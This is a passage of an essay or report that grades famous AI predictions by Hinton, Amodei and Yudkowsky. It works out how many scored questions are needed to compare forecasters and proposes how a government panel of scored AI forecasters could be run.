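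Nardo's explanation is that technical forecasters can extend a trend line, but no trend line predicts how voters will react to job losses. The evidence is thin, since it comes mostly from one man's predictions and Nardo chose how to sort them. It does fit the persuasion tournament, where AI experts did better than superforecasters on AI but climate experts did worse than superforecasters on climate. A legislator could reasonably trust Kokotajlo more about next year's models than about Beijing's response to them, but would need separate scores for the two subjects to know how much more.

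### Hinton on radiologists and Amodei on code

Most famous predictions about AI are remarks made on stage, so an auditor must first decide what they meant. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

| Possible meaning | Verdict for 2021 | Verdict for 2026 |
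|---|---|---|
| AI reads some types of scan better than radiologists | Largely right: in 2020 Google researchers reported a system that beat six radiologists at detecting breast cancer | Right |
| AI does the whole job better | Wrong | Wrong, on the evidence of continuing shortages |
| Hospitals need fewer radiologists | Wrong: the number in the US grew 17% between 2014 and 2023 | Wrong: the US still had a shortage in 2025 |

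In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is the most generous reading of his remark, and it fairly describes the second half, but it doesn't justify his advice in the first half to stop training radiologists. If AI only reads scans better, hospitals still need radiologists for the rest of the job, so the advice made sense only if AI would do the whole job. The advice was also the part a health minister could have acted on, and following it would have made today's shortage worse.

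Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was already true at Anthropic and some companies it works with. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the AI Forecast Ledger's website of prominent AI predictions, marks the forecast as missed. Amodei and the website could both be right, because he may have meant his own company's code, while most listeners would have assumed he meant everyone's.

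The word "writing" is also ambiguous. Suppose an AI produces 900 lines of code in a week and a programmer produces 100, so the AI wrote 90%. If 600 of the AI's lines were temporary scripts that never became part of the product, the AI wrote 300 of the 400 lines in the finished code, or 75%. Amodei could have avoided this dispute by naming the companies, the date and the kind of code he meant.

The AI Forecast Ledger also shows how little a short list of predictions can establish. On 4 September 2026 it contained 11 forecasts, of which five had been settled and one had come true. If those five were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. But the site deliberately collects "the loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It follows good practices, such as stating a rule for each verdict, archiving its sources and recording changes.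 However, one of the figures it uses against Hinton is itself a projection that the US will have 26% more radiologists in 2055 than in 2023.

The site's one hit is also misleading. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with predicting that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had made a bet with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in which he put the probability above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, with a Brier penalty of at most 0.71 against at least 0.85 for Christiano, but he had never said the result was likely.

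*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by four RAND researchers, cites a larger audit, which covered 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. The audit found that the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

### How many questions a track record needs

Suppose one adviser's average Brier score is 0.02 better than another's. This gap is meaningful because, by the earlier formula, it equals the expected penalty for being 14 percentage points away from the right probability on every question (0.14² ≈ 0.02). How many questions would it take to tell that the gap was not just luck?

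On each question, subtract one adviser's penalty from the other's. These differences vary a lot, and a standard deviation of 0.2 is a reasonable assumption. The average of n independent differences then has a standard error of 0.2 ÷ √n. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, so the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² = 19.6² ≈ 384

Even with 384 questions, an adviser who really is better by 0.02 has only about a 50% chance of showing a significant lead, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. The last column of the table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance.

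| True gap in Brier score | Questions for the gap to reach significance | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 384 | 785 |
| 0.05 | 61 | 126 |
| 0.10 | 15 | 31 |

Someone who made one checkable prediction a month would take 32 years to make 384. This is why nobody can tell from their public remarks whether Hinton forecasts better than LeCun. Large differences in skill show up much sooner, which helps explain how the Good Judgment Project could identify its superforecasters after one year.

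The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI often are not. If they came in groups of ten, where the questions in each group depended on the same new models and their differences had a correlation of 0.3, an official would need 3.7 times as many questions, or about 1,420. Comparing many people at once also produces false positives. A panel of 60 contains 1,770 pairs, and if all 60 members were equally skilled, about 88 pairs would still differ "significantly" by chance.

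### How a scored AI panel could work

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows that eminent people will answer monthly questions for researchers. The RAND researchers recommend holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to forecasters who do well. A government could combine these methods with the kind of forecast audits that budget offices do.

The panel would first need a small staff to write questions. The RAND researchers want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, so this staff should not work for AI companies or take their money. The researchers also want standard formats, since a change of wording can move the median forecast for advanced AI by decades. If the panel had a two-year term, like the EU's scientific panel, and each question took up to six months to settle, the staff would have to ask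 about 21 questions a month for the first 18 months to collect 384 results.

Companies could influence some of the answers. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to a public ranking, and OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems. Panel staff should therefore use tests that independent bodies keep private, along with outcomes that are harder for companies to manipulate, such as court filings and audited revenue. Members who work for or advise a company should not forecast its results.

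Officials may object that they can't tell from a probability what to do. The RAND researchers agree that this is one reason governments have made little use of forecasts, and they recommend asking how the outcome would change under different policies. Staff could ask for the probability of a serious AI incident by the end of 2027 with and without a law requiring outside audits. Newsom could have done this with SB 1047. Staff could also ask the official to write down beforehand what he or she would do if the answer were 5%, 30% or 70%. If the plan is the same at all three, the question isn't worth asking. The RAND researchers warn against making such plans automatic, because AI has already passed many impressive milestones without much change in policy.

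Members would then forecast privately. Afterwards they could read one another's reasons and forecast again, and staff would score both rounds. Asking for a new number each time, without showing the last one, would reduce the habit of small adjustments that Bernanke found at the Bank.

Some experts would keep their forecasts near 50% to avoid looking foolish. The Brier score penalizes this. An expert who believes an event is 90% likely but forecasts 60% can expect a score 0.09 worse on that question. Others would refuse to serve. To get more experts to take part, staff could keep individual scores confidential for the first term and publish only the panel's combined forecast. Legislators would then benefit from the best members' judgement without knowing who they were, though this gives up some accountability. Experts who still refused could continue to advise on how AI works and what it can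 do now.

Scoring should be the simplest step if the questions are clear. Every member would answer the same questions, and staff would compare the results with a no-change rule, a simple trend and an AI forecasting system. A panel that could not beat these would add little as a forecaster. The government should base payment or reappointment on a member's score, which honest forecasts improve, and not on coming first. With 60 competitors, a member of average skill is unlikely to win by being honest, and has a better chance with extreme forecasts that occasionally all come true.

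Staff would also have to decide how much weight each record deserves. A short record is mostly luck, so they should count only part of a member's lead over the panel average. If members' true skill varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, and luck on each question has a standard deviation of 0.2, the best estimate is

true lead = measured lead × n ÷ (n + 100)

where 100 is 0.2² ÷ 0.02². A member who is ahead by 0.06 after 50 questions has an estimated true lead of 0.06 × 50 ÷ 150 = 0.02. Nardo's argument is a reason to keep separate weights for technology and politics, but this has a cost. Dividing 384 questions among four subjects leaves 96 for each, so staff could count only about half of a member's lead in any of them. The RAND researchers call it an open problem how to carry such weights over to long-range forecasts. Until someone solves it, the panel should publish its estimates for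 2040 or 2100 without weighting them.

Finally, the panel would publish an annual review of its errors and their causes, as the OBR does. It would also publish shorter updates between reviews, because annual reports alone would be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s, as some company leaders expect. Critics would quote the panel's worst errors, as they do the CBO's.

The panel could also lose points for a useful warning if the government acted on it, just as the EU panel may never learn whether its alerts were justified. CBO can isolate the effect of new tariffs because customs officials record the revenue, but nobody can count the incidents that a new rule prevented.
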